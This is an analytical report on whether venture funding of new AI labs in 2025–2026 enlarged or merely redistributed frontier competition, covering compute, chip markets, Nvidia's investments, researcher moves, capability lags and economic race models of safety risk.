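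The Thinking Machines row uses FutureSearch's estimate that the lab's April 2026 Google Cloud contract, worth "single-digit billions", covers 50–200 megawatts. In May the lab also ordered 5,000 Nvidia B300 chips for $471.7 million. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop have not published the size of their clusters. If the last two spent their whole seed rounds on renting chips for a year, they would add about 105,000.

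The four labs in the table would have 3–5% as many chips as the five largest had at the end of 2025. This comparison overstates the four labs' relative size because their own figures are from 2026. If the five largest tripled their chips in 2026, as the worldwide total did in 2025, the four would have only 1–2% as many.

SpaceXAI's 10% has also become hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the Memphis site that Anthropic now rents at the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. Counting compute by user instead of owner would move those chips from an entrant to an established lab.

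The difference was smaller in 2023, when a startup could match Anthropic's compute with one good funding round. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending that year at $433 million. Renting the cluster Inflection planned in 2023 would cost slightly more than that at today's prices. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $10 billion a quarter on compute, which is more than SSI has raised in total and more than any of the neolabs could match.

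Even with future contracts, the new labs would have far less computing capacity than OpenAI. FutureSearch, whose forecasts are produced by AI, expects Discovery Loop to have 0.21 gigawatts in 2028, Reflection 0.12 and SSI 0.29, or about 0.6 gigawatts in total. OpenAI's internal forecast for its own capacity in 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Thinking Machines' planned gigawatt would narrow the gap if the lab can pay for it.

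### When one lab's purchase is another's delay

Chip factories and data centers take years to build, so the supply of computing power for the next few months is nearly fixed, and a neolab that rents chips in that time mostly takes them from other buyers. For example, if cloud companies can install 100,000 chips in a quarter and buyers want 110,000 at the current rent, the rent rises until buyers give up or postpone renting 10,000. If a neolab then arrives with enough money for another 5,000, the rent rises further, until other buyers have given up or postponed 15,000.

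Chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Money alone could not buy enough capacity, according to Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, and OpenAI shut its video service Sora to free chips for other work. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost far more than similar capacity under multi-year deals, as TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reported from the company's filing. Anthropic was therefore bidding against the neolabs for the same spare capacity, which raised the price for all of them.

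The chips a neolab rents would not necessarily have gone to a frontier lab otherwise. The five largest labs used about 38% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, assuming some 16 million H100-equivalents were running. The rest ran recommendation systems, video generators, biology models, smaller companies' language models and much else. When rents rise, the buyers who can pay least drop out, and they are more likely to be universities or small companies than OpenAI. This suggests that neolabs moved some computing power from other uses to frontier research.

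The number of chips involved is also small. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. All the chips in the entrants' table equal one to two weeks of those shipments. If neolabs delayed anyone's frontier model by taking chips it needed, the delay was probably short.

### How demand becomes supply

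The fixed-supply argument fails over several years, because high rents pay for new data centers and factories. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Some of that growth comes from better chips and would have happened with fewer buyers, but much of it comes from spending that nobody would have approved without expecting customers.

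Some parts of the supply chain can expand faster than others. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to put delivered hardware into service in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. A data center with its power supply usually takes a year or more to build, and a new memory factory takes longer. Memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Orders placed in 2026 may therefore add little to supply until 2028.

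Supply can also grow quickly and still fall behind demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model in which the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, though it cautions that the two are difficult to compare directly. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If that is right, another billion dollars for a neolab mostly changes who gets the next chips, and adds to the total supply only later.

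How much a contract helps a cloud company borrow to build a data center depends on who signs it, because lenders want to know that the tenant will still be paying in five years. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of the cloud company Nebius, recalled at an event held by The Information that during an earlier shortage startups signed "crazy three- and four-year deals" without knowing whether they would survive that long. Such contracts are poor security for a loan. Anthropic's commitments are much better security, and far larger. The company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion in commitments. Reflection's two contracts total $7.3 billion, less than half a percent of those two figures combined.

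xAI was the exception among the entrants, because it put up data centers itself. Before SpaceX bought it, it was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026). Its Memphis site was a real addition to the supply, and Mistral has begun to build on a much smaller scale. The other neolabs mostly rent, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate.

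Building a data center also costs more than most neolabs could raise. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, which is 19 times Thinking Machines' seed round. Thinking Machines has announced a gigawatt, so somebody else has to finance it and rent it to the lab.

The share of computing power left for the entrants may also shrink each year. Epoch AI describes a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration, and growth that fast would need an enormous increase in construction. But it shows why neolabs cannot count on renting what the leaders don't use.

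### Why Nvidia funds so many labs

Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Mistral, xAI, SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Ineffable. Its reasons for investing so widely have more to do with the years after the chip shortage than with selling chips to these labs during it, when it could sell the same chips to someone else.

Nvidia's largest customers are trying to reduce their dependence on it. Google has its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, and Anthropic runs mostly on those two. OpenAI has developed its own chip with Broadcom for running its models. If a few labs with their own chips came to dominate AI, they could push Nvidia's prices down or stop buying from it. Dozens of smaller labs, none able to design a chip, would be more dependable customers. A lab that starts on Nvidia's systems also writes its software for them, which makes it harder to switch later. The SSI deal also took a TPU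 customer from Google.

Nvidia can also profit from the investments themselves, because it holds a stake in any lab it backed that succeeds. It learns early what new research will require of its hardware, and its talks with Reflection suggest it may get the first chance to buy a lab that decides to sell.

Critics call such vendor financing circular. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a lab that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports the full amount as sales. About three-quarters of the price is gross profit, so the chips cost Nvidia about $250 million to supply. In effect, it has swapped them for shares valued at $1 billion, a valuation it helped to set. If many sales worked this way, Nvidia's revenue would overstate the demand for AI. In a slump, its customers would then stop buying just as its stakes in them lost their value. Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent heavily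 to their customers in the late 1990s and took large losses when those customers failed.

Nvidia rejected the comparison in a November 2025 memo to analysts, saying that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backs earn most of their money from outside customers. The first point has weakened, since Nvidia put more than $40 billion into AI companies in the four months from January 2026. The second is true of OpenAI, which received most of that money. OpenAI ended September with $50 billion in annualized revenue, according to a *Financial Times* report that Deutscher cites. The second point is not true of SSI, which sells nothing, or of Reflection, whose revenue is probably tiny compared with its rent, so investors pay for the chips those labs buy.

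A better reply is that Nvidia hardly needs to invent demand while its chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid $1 billion in cash for the same hardware, giving it to a neolab in return for shares costs Nvidia the full $1 billion, not $250 million. Nvidia would have reported the same sales either way, which answers most of the charge about inflated revenue, at least for 2026. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia's investments also largely determine which labs get chips.

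The charge would be stronger again in a glut, and there were early signs of strain in late 2026. Rental prices slipped in November. In June, Epoch AI had projected that capital spending at the five largest cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow or draw down savings to keep building at the same pace, which would weaken the argument, often made by Nvidia's defenders, that its biggest customers pay out of their own profits.

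### Moving a researcher and adding one

Five neolabs whose headcounts are known (SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection, Discovery Loop and Flapping Airplanes) employ about 500 people in total. Flapping Airplanes has only a couple of dozen, according to *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026). The five have raised about $17 billion, or $34 million per employee. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned roughly $14 million per employee, which implies a staff of between 2,100 and 3,400 that spring. Neolabs have therefore taken few people from the established labs, although those few include some of the most senior.

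Nobody publishes a complete record of who moves where. The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire, a venture firm that follows careers through public profiles. In May 2025 it reported that Anthropic still employed 80% of the people who had joined two years earlier, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. That ratio partly reflects how fast Anthropic was hiring, but it suggests that before the neolab boom the established labs were already losing people mainly to one another.

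SignalFire gave no such retention figures for neolabs, most of which were too new. The review of Thinking Machines' founding team found that 69% of its 42 members were still there after about fifteen months, close to the share OpenAI kept after two years. The comparison is rough because the sample is small and founding members get more outside offers than ordinary staff.

The pay offers of 2025 are better documented than researchers' moves. Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited for Meta's new lab and, according to Epoch AI, delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years.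 OpenAI responded with special bonuses, and the *Wall Street Journal* put the company's average stock pay for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee.

In 2026, much of the incentive to stay at an established lab came from its rising share price. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion the following May. An employee who received $1 million of shares at the first price held about $5 million at the second, before dilution, but lost any shares that hadn't vested if they left. To hire that employee, a neolab had to offer a stake that might grow even faster, which partly explains why neolab founders want so much money and divide so much equity among a few people.

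### The option to leave

A researcher who could found a funded lab can bargain for higher pay without founding one. In a hypothetical case, a senior researcher earns $5 million a year, and she and three colleagues could raise $500 million at a post-money valuation of $2.5 billion. They would sell a fifth of the company and keep 20% each, and later rounds would halve her stake to 10%. If the lab has a one in ten chance of eventually selling for $5 billion, and her shares are otherwise worthless, her stake is worth $50 million on average, or ten years' pay.

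Her employer now has to make staying worth about as much as leaving, which it can do by raising her pay, promising her more chips or letting her run her own project. It may have to do the same for colleagues who could make a similar threat, including some who don't want to leave. Investors' willingness to fund neolabs can therefore raise costs at OpenAI or Google even in a year when nobody resigns, an effect that counts of departures don't measure.

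Failure would also hurt the researcher less than the example implies. If the lab does badly, a larger company may license its technology and hire its founders, as happened in 2024, or she can go back to her old employer. California does not enforce agreements that bar staff from joining competitors, but Britain does within limits. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers in Britain on paid leave for up to a year.

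Neolabs caused only part of the rise in pay. Meta made its largest offers because its own models had fallen behind, at a time when only a handful of neolabs had raised a billion dollars. The established labs can also afford to outbid one another, since a company that earns $14 million per employee loses little by paying its best people several million more. And perhaps only a few hundred people have results or colleagues famous enough to let them found a lab, so an ordinary engineer can only threaten to join one.

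These moves add to the number of researchers only if a newcomer to the field eventually fills a vacancy. When someone leaves OpenAI for a neolab, OpenAI may hire a replacement from Google, and Google may hire one from a university. The chain ends when an employer hires a newcomer or leaves the post empty. A move can still be useful without adding anyone, if the researcher's old employer would never have let her try her idea. Several 2026 founders give roughly that reason for leaving.

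A doctorate takes about five years, so most of the students attracted by the salaries of 2025 will finish around 2030 or later. Hiring from universities is faster, but it leaves fewer people to teach new researchers. Stanford's AI Index found that 41% of new American and Canadian AI doctorates went into industry in 2011 and 71% in 2022. Professors have also moved to industry, including the founders of Noeri, and each of them might have taught a dozen more researchers by staying.

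Hiring engineers and scientists from other fields is the quickest way to increase the total number of AI researchers. Several of Anthropic's founders trained as physicists, and people have since come from mathematics, neuroscience and finance. The best-known ways to enter the field are programs at the established labs, such as OpenAI's residency and Anthropic's fellowships, which pay newcomers while they learn. A neolab with fifty people and two years of cash has more reason to hire someone who already knows the work. Neolabs may have to recruit more widely as they grow. Reflection may have done so when it went from 60 employees to about 230, but it has not published where the new employees came from.

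AI agents may make the number of researchers matter less. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Mirendil's small model, which one researcher trained with the help of agents, is an early example of how they could help a neolab. But agents run on chips, so a lab that replaces scarce researchers with agents needs more computing power, the resource in which the entrants are furthest behind.

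## How many serious competitors there were in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, five Western labs passed all three tests for a serious competitor: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Four would have passed in the spring of 2023. Investors put about $87 billion into entrants between those dates. Other reasonable definitions of a serious competitor give a bigger change in the number.

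### Turning a score into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score, and harder tests reveal more about a model's general ability. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In theory, a ten-point gap means the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The rise has been steady, so a gap in points can be converted into months. For example, SpaceX released Grok 4.6, which scored 156.2, on August 12, 2026. The trend line for the leading models had passed that level around January 10, so Grok 4.6 was seven months behind on release and almost eleven months behind by December 5.

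These lags could be wrong by several months. The 90% range for Grok 4.6's score, 154.5 to 158.3, covers about three months of progress. The lags also depend on the method used to estimate them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points in 2026 and estimated the lag at four months, but at the trend of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months.

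The published ECI scores used here stop in mid-August. Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index in October, which covers later models. Private questions or answers make up 60% of that index, so developers cannot easily train for it. The scale is too new to convert into months.

| Lab | Best ECI score, to August 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
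| Anthropic | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | First place (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | about 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| SpaceX | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) | 50 or less |
| Meta | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) | 50 or less |
| Thinking Machines | 150.2 (Inkling-Small) | 30.6 (Inkling 2 Small) |
| Mistral | 142.5 (Mistral Medium 3.5) | – |
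| Reflection AI | – | 17.7 (Beam) |

In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the ranking reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A Gemini model came next with 50, so no Grok or Muse model in the ranking can have scored higher than that. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that those two models also lead the ECI. The order changes with the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

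### The entrants, one by one

| Entrant | Best general model | Months behind the leader | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Decides its own direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok 4.7 | at most 11 | 615,000, about half now rented to Anthropic | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | about 12–14 | 53,000–173,000 | Yes |
| Reflection AI | Beam | 11–14 by its own tests | 53,000–97,000 | Yes, but Nvidia may buy it |
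| Mistral | Large 4 | at most 22 | 35,000 | Yes |
| SSI | None released | Unknown | about 23,000 | Yes |
| Mirendil | A small research model | Unranked | up to 55,000 | Yes |
| AMI Labs, Ineffable, Discovery Loop, Flapping Airplanes, Humans& | None released | – | 22,000–55,000 each | Yes |
| World Labs | World models only | – | Unknown | Not after AMD's purchase |
| Inflection, Adept, Character.AI | Stopped training their own large models | – | – | No, their leaders left for Microsoft, Amazon and Google |

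For the labs founded in 2025 and 2026, the compute column shows how much computing power they could rent for a year if they spent all their funding on it.

SpaceX narrowly qualifies as a serious competitor. Based on Grok 4.6's ECI score alone, it would fall more than a year behind around January 10, 2027. It has since released Grok 4.7, which Deutscher (2026) covered in September in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Grok 4.7 has no published ECI score, but it did well on at least one narrow benchmark, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests tax work. It passed 5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.8% for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

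Thinking Machines is the closest to joining SpaceX as a serious competitor. Inkling 2 Small has no ECI score either, but it trails two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by only about a point on Artificial Analysis's index. Earlier versions of those two scored 152.0 and 154.4 on the ECI. If Inkling 2 Small belongs in that range, it is 12 to 14 months behind, which is too close to the limit to tell whether it qualifies. The lab may already have 100,000 H100-equivalents, but it fails the compute test for now because it has not closed the funding round that would pay for its next chips.

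Reflection compares Beam with GLM 5.2 and says Beam approaches Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, according to Huxiu's *美国版 DeepSeek 交卷了* (2026). Those models' ECI scores would put Beam 11 to 14 months behind. Artificial Analysis ranks Beam far below Inkling 2 Small, so the real lag is probably longer.

Mistral does worse on the ECI than on the coding test where Medium 3.5 did well. By the ECI, Medium 3.5 was 15 months behind when it was released in April 2026 and 22 months behind by December. The 22-month figure probably overstates Mistral's lag, because the company has since released Large 4, which solved nearly as many graphics-chip programming tasks as Inkling 2 Small. Mistral fails the compute test either way.

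The estimated lags for Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection may also be too short. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for public tests. When Artificial Analysis switched its index to mostly private test material, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new index is also harder, which may explain part of the increase.

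### How the definition changes the count

A fair comparison with 2023 has to specify a date within that year. In mid-June 2023, GPT-4 had been out for three months and Inflection had not yet announced its $1.3 billion round.

| Definition | Mid-June 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within three months of the best model | 1: OpenAI | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Within about twelve months | 4: the established labs | 5 with SpaceX, or 6 with Thinking Machines |
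| Able to fund a frontier-scale run | 4–7 | 6–14 |
| All three tests | 4 | 5 |

OpenAI had no close competitor in 2023. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. By December 2026 three labs were within three months of the lead. Google qualifies because Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, above the 57 of GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model available in early September. All three labs were building large models before 2023, so new entrants did not cause the increase in competition at the very top.

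The trend of 14 points a year does not apply to 2023, so the twelve-month count for that year compares models directly. The best language models of mid-2022 were OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Google's PaLM. By June 2023, Google had replaced PaLM with PaLM 2, Anthropic was selling Claude, and Meta had reported that its largest Llama model was about as good as PaLM.

This count depends on the exact date. Later that June, Inflection announced its round and said its first model matched GPT-3.5, which was then seven months old. There might therefore have been five serious competitors in July 2023, the same number as in December 2026.

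The funding row depends on what counts as frontier scale. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. At $2.50 per chip-hour, GPT-5's final run would cost $116 million and Grok 4's would cost $880 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, at the same ratios as before, a model like GPT-5 would cost $0.5–1.2 billion and one like Grok 4 would cost $3.9–9.1 billion. Nine entrants besides SpaceX have raised enough for a model like GPT-5: Mistral, SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection, AMI, Ineffable, Discovery Loop, Flapping Airplanes and Mirendil. Only SSI clearly has the money for one like Grok 4, and even SSI might run short.

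Having enough money for a training run has been a poor predictor of which companies keep competing. GPT-4's training would cost about $35 million at today's prices, or $155–366 million including experiments. By June 2023, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had each raised at least $193 million, enough on paper to cover the low end of that range, but all three had given up within fifteen months.

These counts leave out Chinese labs such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also widened the field. They used money from Chinese companies and investors to get to less than a year behind the leader.

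### The case that the money enlarged the field

On this view, xAI proved that an entrant could reach the frontier, several other entrants now train large models from scratch, and Anthropic's history shows that a spin-out may need years to take the lead. If so, the field has already grown, but a count in 2026 is too early to show by how much.

How successful xAI looks depends on the index. Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first in July 2025. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and within two points of Anthropic's best model. The ECI is less favorable. It put Grok 4 at 146.9 and OpenAI's o3-pro at 147.5, a difference within the margin of error. It put Grok 4.6 five points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and their 90% ranges do not overlap. Grok 4.6 did best on multi-step tasks, which the two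 indexes probably weight differently. On both indexes, xAI came within months of the leaders twice, which no other entrant has done.

Several entrants train their own large models. Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection each released one in 2026, and Reflection says it trained its model without distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). Their training runs were small. Inkling's used about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and a forty-fifth of the figure for Grok 4. A lab with $2 billion could match GPT-5's training compute, but GPT-5 was sixteen months old by December 2026, so matching it would no longer put a lab within a year of the frontier.

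The comparison with Anthropic is the most interesting of the three claims because it can be checked against release dates. Anthropic was about two and a half years old when it released Claude 2 in July 2023. Claude 2 scored 119.5 on the ECI, 6.7 points below the original GPT-4, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the pace of the time. Claude 3 Opus then took a narrow lead in February 2024. Thinking Machines was 21 months old when it released Inkling 2 Small, which was 12 to 14 months behind the leader, so it is doing no worse than Anthropic did.

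It is now harder for new labs to compete because the frontier moves 14 points a year instead of 6. In 2023, one good funding round would also have bought as much compute as Anthropic had, which is no longer true.

Radical Ventures is the most explicit supporter of the view that the field has grown. It calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier. It also says some founding teams now form at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford and raise money without ever having worked in industry. Those founders did not leave an established lab, so they are better evidence of growth than another departure from Google. But Radical invests in neolabs, and it expects most of them to fall short of the frontier.

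### The case that it redistributed what was there

The opposing argument is that the same labs still lead. Epoch AI lists 23 models released since March 2023 that had the highest score among reasoning or non-reasoning models when they came out. OpenAI made 14 of them, Google 5 and Anthropic 4. No entrant made any, and neither did Meta, which had more money than all the entrants. Meta's absence suggests that larger funding rounds alone would not have put an entrant on the list.

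Large companies also absorbed most of the early entrants. Of the five that raised at least $100 million in 2023 (Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Mistral and xAI), three ended in license-and-hire deals and xAI became part of SpaceX. Only Mistral is still independent and has its original founders. The xAI merger is a weaker example of redistribution than the license-and-hire deals because SpaceX had no frontier model of its own. But Morningstar's analysis of the leases to Anthropic, an established leader, supports the redistribution view, as does the British finding that Inflection's exit hardly affected competition. Radical Ventures expects the number of possible buyers to shrink, so redistribution of the kind seen in 2024 may become less common even if more labs fail.

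Many of the newer labs also avoid competing directly on general models. Besides the labs already described, Radical lists Core Automation and Adaption Labs, which work on continual learning, and Inception Labs, whose models generate whole blocks of text at once, then refine them, which could make answers much faster. Such labs won't appear in a ranking of general models for years, if ever.

This fact explains why the count is low, but it is weak evidence that the money achieved nothing. Researchers who leave to try something their old employer would not have funded add a line of research, so the fact fits redistribution less well than it seems to.

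### What would have happened without the rounds

Both arguments depend on what would have happened in the same years without the large early rounds, which nobody can observe. The alternatives would probably have been different for founders, investors and chips.

Most founders would probably have stayed in their previous jobs. Radical counts more than 40 neolab founders from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three leading labs combined. Some people who left startups, such as Noam Shazeer and Barret Zoph, returned to their old employers. These examples overstate how willing founders were to stay, since people who leave a startup are the ones most willing to work for a large company.

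It is harder to say what the established labs would have gained by keeping the people who left to found new ones. Google DeepMind supplied the most founders and is still within three months of the leader. OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati in 2024, then made eight of the eleven reasoning models that set ECI records from 2025 to August 2026. These labs may have had enough good researchers that the departures did little harm and the new labs' work mostly added to the field's total output, or they may have moved even faster with the people they lost. The frontier has advanced steadily since 2024, which slightly favors the first explanation, because a serious loss of talent should have slowed it. But labs also found better methods and bought far more chips over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of such a loss.

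If investors had put all $43 billion raised by neolabs into OpenAI and Anthropic instead, the two companies' combined funding would have been about 14% higher. The extra money might have changed little, since Anthropic had used only a small part of what it raised, and Radical argues that the real constraint on AI labs is now guaranteed access to chips for several years. Without the neolabs, some of the money might have gone to other startups or stayed out of venture capital.

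Smaller rounds would probably have been enough to produce a first model roughly a year behind the frontier, given how little Inkling and Beam cost to train. The larger sums help labs recruit famous researchers and attempt the next, more expensive model. Of the entrants, only xAI has so far shown what it can do at that scale.

Unlike the other new labs, xAI built its own data centers, and probably faster than another buyer of the same chips would have. Without xAI's funding rounds, Grok would not exist, and Anthropic would have had about 300,000 fewer H100-equivalents to rent during the 2026 chip shortage. The neolabs that rent their chips have so few that the leading labs' plans would not have changed much without them.

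Customers who want the best model would have noticed little difference, since the three leading labs would still have made it. Organizations that want an open-weight model but cannot use a Chinese one would have lost out. Without Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection, their main options would have been models from Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which earn their money from other products and could stop releasing open models at any time.

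## What more competitors mean for safety

Five labs passed the tests for a serious competitor in December 2026, one more than in early 2023. An extra lab can make AI more dangerous by pushing the others to hurry or by being careless itself. It could also make AI safer by setting a better example.

### A race between teams

Much of the later work on this question starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' choices add no risk.

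A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The variable µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the full skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 10, it gains only a tenth of that gap.

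Suppose e and µ are both 1 and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point, however many rivals it has. Winning rather than losing is worth s, the team's safety level. The cut also makes the team's AI one point more likely to fail, but that matters only if the team would have won anyway. With n teams, the chance of that is 1/n, so each team is less likely to suffer from its own cuts when there are more rivals. The teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = 1/n. (The general formula is s = µ/en, with a maximum of 1.) The risk of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams, which choose a safety level of 0.5, and 80% with five, which choose 0.2.

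The formulas give these risks of disaster when e is 1:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually raise the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and they rarely win in a field of five.

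### Models that changed the result

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the slightest lead guarantees victory, and teams are safest when they know least. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and harm caused by the loser. With luck included, public knowledge of everyone's capability is usually safer than private knowledge, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. The race also becomes more dangerous as the loser's conduct matters more to overall safety. That applies to AI labs, since a company can sell a harmful product without having the best model.

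Newer models differ on how the number of competitors affects safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which a fixed pool of resources is divided among firms. With more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

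Gan (2026) quantified a similar argument in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his simulation, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so only the direction of the change is informative. In another version, each lab adds a fixed amount of risk of its own. Labs can then slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rose in every case he calculated.

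*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached the opposite result a year earlier. In its model, the least careful player sets the risk for everyone, and two players are the worst case. Loosening precautions raises the danger to a player whether it wins or loses, but improves its chance of winning less when the field is crowded. The result holds if the players fear catastrophe much more than they want to win. By Polborn's formula, five players would be more reckless than two if each valued winning ten times as much as avoiding catastrophe.

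Even in his model, a newcomer can do harm if it is more reckless than every lab already in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programs working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each lab independently had a 10% chance of being run that way, the chance of having at least one such lab would be 19% with two labs and 41% with five.

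### Whether entrants push the leaders

The version of the 2013 model in which everyone's capability is public fits the AI industry best, because labs publish test scores. In that version, the strongest team always wins and only has to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. Suppose e is 1 and three labs have capabilities of 9.0, 8.6 and 8.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.4. Adding a fourth lab at 7.0 would not change that, but adding one at 8.9 would cut it to 0.1.

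In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were within three months of one another, and SpaceX, the closest entrant, was up to 11 months behind. If competitive pressure comes mainly from close rivals, the three leaders would have been under nearly the same pressure had no investor funded a new lab. The exception was the summer of 2025, when xAI briefly had one of the best models in the world.

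Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a compatible result for two firms. If the shared danger is high enough, the leader can race a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pause, even while the follower keeps racing. The leader resumes only when safety research or the follower catches up. But the pause is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built. Safe Superintelligence, which has published nothing, could therefore worry the leaders more than its known resources justify.

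There are few documented cases of a leading lab changing a release or a safety rule because of a competitor, and none clearly involves a venture-funded entrant alone. In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward after DeepSeek's reasoning model came out, but a Chinese hedge fund had funded DeepSeek. That April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days under competitive pressure, and named Google, Meta and xAI among OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI said its testing had become more efficient. Also that April, OpenAI revised its safety framework, stating that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

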